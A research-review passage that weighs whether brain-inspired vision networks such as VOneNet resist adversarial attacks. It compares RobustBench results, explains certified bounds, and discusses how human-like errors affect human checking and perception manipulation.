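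*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) makes the broader objection that most evidence for networks resembling human vision comes from predicting responses to large collections of images, in which many features vary together. A network could do well by using a feature that merely accompanies the one people use. Psychological experiments change one property at a time to test a hypothesis. The paper argues that networks explain almost none of the findings from these experiments, and that such experiments should guide the choice of models.

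In their reply *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses* (2023), Golan, Taylor and colleagues argue that if today's networks fail an experiment, researchers can build others that express better hypotheses. In another reply, *Let's move forward* (2023), DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues argue that vision science needs both models that accept any image as input and a common scheme for evaluating them.

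Both replies are good defences of using neural networks in research. They are less useful to a hospital that wants to rely on one particular network, because the hospital needs that network's hypothesis to be right. Later work has also provided some of the more targeted tests that were called for. For example, Reznik and colleagues used controversial images to compare robustly trained networks with people.

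A direct test of a shared mechanism would be to remove it from both the brain and the model. When Dapello and colleagues removed the noise from VOneNet, the model lost most of its protection against small attacks. To show that noise also protects primate vision, someone would have to reduce the variability of an animal's neurons and find that its vision became easier to fool.

Lucas Piper, who developed EVNets, gave another reason to trust brain-like networks when he told the Champalimaud Foundation that resembling the brain makes such algorithms "more inherently understandable". This is plausible for the front end. Its filters are fixed and follow short equations, so an engineer can work out what each one computes and trace certain faults to it, such as poor handling of dim images. But the layers behind it, which do most of the object recognition, are those of an ordinary trained network.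 Resemblance to V1 also doesn't explain much if most of V1 is itself unexplained. NIST cautions that a transparent system isn't necessarily accurate or secure, so people would still need to check a network they understand, though understanding it makes checking easier.

### Does sharing the mechanism make a network robust?

Mineault and colleagues tested this premise in a simulation. They adversarially trained a small network, the teacher, to stand in for the brain. Unlike a real brain, it was something they could record from as much as they liked. They then trained student networks on simple one-dimensional signals. Some students learned only the teacher's labels, while others also learned to match its internal activity, so that inputs that produced similar activity in the teacher did so in the student too. The matching used only unaltered signals.

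With the smallest training set and an l∞ budget of 0.16, students that learned only the labels got 45% right under attack, while students that also matched the teacher's activity got 62%. Robustness can therefore be transferred from one system to another through the first system's responses to ordinary inputs, even if the second is never trained on adversarial examples. This is the best evidence that training on brain recordings could work in principle.

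Making networks robust by matching brain activity faces several obstacles in practice. Student networks that received adversarial training instead of activity matching reached 68%, and combining the two gained at most 1 percentage point over adversarial training alone. In a similar simulation with CIFAR-10, noise in the teacher network's activity reduced the benefit of matching, and enough noise eliminated it. Real brain recordings are noisy. The teacher was also robust by design, whereas recordings from monkey IT suggest that the brain areas researchers copy may not be robust in the relevant way. Mineault and colleagues call the direct path from neural data to robustness "rather narrow", but they are more hopeful that understanding the brain will inspire new methods.

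Published results for real networks are hard to compare because the studies used different images, budgets and attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, avoids this problem by running AutoAttack on every network at the same budget. Its rules exclude networks whose responses to the same image vary randomly, so VOneNet isn't eligible.

The table lists the main figures. Results with the same letter can be compared with one another, and those marked "none" cannot be compared with any other row. MeanSparse adds an operation to the network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained. A mathematical proof covers most of the certified network's score under attack.

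| Network | Images | Budget | Attack | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | CIFAR-10 | l∞, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 94.8 | 0.0 | A |
| Mądry and colleagues, robustly trained | CIFAR-10 | l∞, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 87.1 | 44.0 | A |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, robustly trained | CIFAR-10 | l∞, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 93.7 | 73.7 | A |
| MeanSparse, robustly trained | CIFAR-10 | l∞, 8/255 | Adaptive PGD | 93.6 | 73.1 | A |
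| Certified network | CIFAR-10 | l∞, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 44.7 | 32.6 | A |
| Su and Kempe, small network with V1 model | CIFAR-10 | l∞, 8/255 | PGD | – | 9.5 | B |
| Su and Kempe, small robustly trained network | CIFAR-10 | l∞, 8/255 | AutoAttack | – | 26.2 | B |
| Leading CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench, robustly trained | CIFAR-100 | l∞, 8/255 | Strongest known | 75.2 | 42.7 | None |
| Swin-L, robustly trained | ImageNet | l∞, 4/255 | AutoAttack | 79.7 | 62.3 | C |
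| ResNet-101, robustly trained | ImageNet | l∞, 4/255 | AutoAttack | 71.0 | 42.2 | C |
| VOneNet | ImageNet | Several norms, l∞ up to 1/255 | PGD | 71.7 | 51.1 | D |
| ResNet-50, robustly trained | ImageNet | Several norms, l∞ up to 1/255 | PGD | 62.4 | 52.3 | D |
| CORnet-S trained to match IT | Single objects | l∞, 0.001 | PGD | – | 20.9 above baseline | None |

VOneNet faced l∞ attacks at most a quarter the size of those the ResNet-101 faced (last column), so its higher score, 51.1% against 42.2%, doesn't show that it is more robust.

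Group D is the most favourable to brain-inspired models, because its attacks were too small to require the ResNet-50's protection, which had reduced that network's accuracy on clean images. Even so, no brain-inspired network beat a robustly trained one under attack in any group.

The table's only figure for training on neural data is a gain over an ordinary network, so it doesn't show how robust the method would make a network. Mineault and colleagues criticise the field for relying on comparisons with ordinary networks and recommend comparing networks trained on neural data with the best existing defences.

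### The limits of adversarial training

Adversarial training has serious limits of its own, which is a good reason to keep looking for alternatives. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of artificially generated images and fitted the results with a formula. For training images of perfect quality, it is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is a loss that combines errors on clean and attacked images, N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the results. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but E remains however much anyone spends.

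The fitted curve predicts that accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 will level off near 90%. Reaching the human estimate would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. These predictions extrapolate to hundreds of millions of times the computation of any network in the study, and they assume that training methods don't improve. The predicted ceiling agrees with the human estimate, but that estimate comes from only three people, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

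Methods have improved, but slowly. The best accuracy on RobustBench is now 30 percentage points above that of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, but as of April 2026 the leading entry still dated from 2024.

### Do test results carry over to use?

A robustness score can overstate how well a model resists even the type of attack it was tested against. On RobustBench, MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it in first place, but an attack adapted to its extra operation cut this to 73.10%. The score of a defence built around a differential equation fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators added adversarial examples computed on the network it was based on.

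An attack can only give an upper limit on robust accuracy, because somebody may later find a better attack. A certified defence gives a lower limit by proving that no perturbation within the budget can change the label. One way to do this is to track the range of values that each unit could take. If a unit computes w · x + b and each input can change by up to ε, then

w · x + b − ε Σ|wᵢ| ≤ output ≤ w · x + b + ε Σ|wᵢ|

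The evaluator works out this range for every unit in one layer and uses the results to find the ranges in the next. The label is certified if the lowest possible score for the correct category is above the highest possible score for every other category.

Suppose the score for "cat" is 2x₁ − x₂, the inputs are 0.5 and 0.4, and each can change by up to ε = 0.1. The score is 0.6 and can change by up to 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, so it stays between 0.3 and 0.9. If the score for "dog" can't exceed 0.2, the label is certain to stay "cat". If "dog" could reach 0.4, the calculation wouldn't show whether the label can change, because the lowest score for "cat" and the highest for "dog" might require different changes to the image.

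The certified network in the table is proven robust on 32.24% of images and classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so its accuracy against the strongest possible attack at 8/255 must lie between those figures. The 73.7% at the top of the leaderboard is much less certain. The certified network's guarantee came with a large loss of accuracy, and it gets more than half of the unaltered images wrong. However, it dates from 2020 and isn't a guide to what certified defences can do today.

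Even a proof of robustness applies only to changes within the norm ball. Without any attacker, switching to another manufacturer's scanner can alter the contrast and grain of an entire image, which may be a far larger change than 8/255. None of the scores in the table measures how a network would handle such a change. The Champalimaud Foundation rightly presents the usefulness of EVNets for medical scans as still to be established.

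NIST asks for test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, and notes that some kinds of failure do more harm than others. For the scanner project, this would mean testing on scans from machines that supplied no training images, and counting missed tumours separately from false alarms. The hospital should decide beforehand what error rates it can accept. It would also need to test an ordinary network trained with good data augmentation, to find out whether the model of early vision is worth having. Conditions change after deployment, so somebody has to keep monitoring the results. If someone might attack the system, as with forged documents, people who know exactly how the defence works should try to break it.

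### Mistakes that the supervisor also makes

Researchers often treat human-like errors as a good sign, and these errors do have one advantage, which is that people can anticipate them. Staff who read scans can expect a human-like network to struggle with a dark or blurred scan, because they would struggle with it themselves. It is harder to plan for a network that fails on scans that look clear to them.

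But many organisations also expect a person to catch the network's mistakes, and this works less well if the person tends to make the same ones. If the network and the person each get a fraction q of images wrong, and their error consistency is κ, then

P(both wrong) = q² + κ · q(1 − q)

Suppose a person and a network are each wrong about 5% of images. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25% of images. On cue-conflict images, the average κ was 0.068 between a person and a ResNet-50, and 0.331 between two people. With a κ of 0.068, both would be wrong on 0.57% of images, and with a κ of 0.331, on 1.8%. Making the network's errors as human-like as another person's would therefore roughly triple the number of images that both get wrong, even though neither became less accurate. The values of κ for medical scans may be quite different, but more human-like errors would still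 increase the number of shared mistakes.

The adversarial images that Bartoldson and colleagues called "deceptive" made up 39% of the invalid images, or about 280. On each one, the network and most of the human observers gave the same wrong answer. A supervisor who looked at one would probably have approved the network's mistake.

This isn't a reason to prefer networks with bizarre errors. Predictable failures are probably better if nobody checks the output. If a person checks it, the organisation can make the check more independent by giving them information the network didn't have, such as an earlier scan of the same patient.

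### Models of perception as tools for influencing it

Mineault and colleagues list predicting what a person will perceive among the benefits of digital twins, because it could help machines and people work together. It would also help anyone who wanted to change what people perceive. Gaziv and colleagues' experiments with robustly trained networks showed that a more accurate model of human vision makes such attacks more effective.

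So far the danger seems limited. The changes in those experiments were plainly visible, and the effects of nearly invisible ones are tiny. At 2/255, people chose the predicted image 52% of the time instead of 50%. Over a million choices, that would mean 20,000 more in the intended direction, which could matter to an advertiser or a political campaign. However, participants were answering questions like which of two omelettes looked more like a cat, and influencing those answers is very different from changing what somebody buys or believes.

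Keeping brain-inspired models secret wouldn't remove the risk, because an ordinary ResNet-50 with adversarial training was enough to produce the strongest effects so far. But if a network closely copied human vision, anyone with its weights could compute an image that fools the network, and the same image would be more likely to fool the person checking it.
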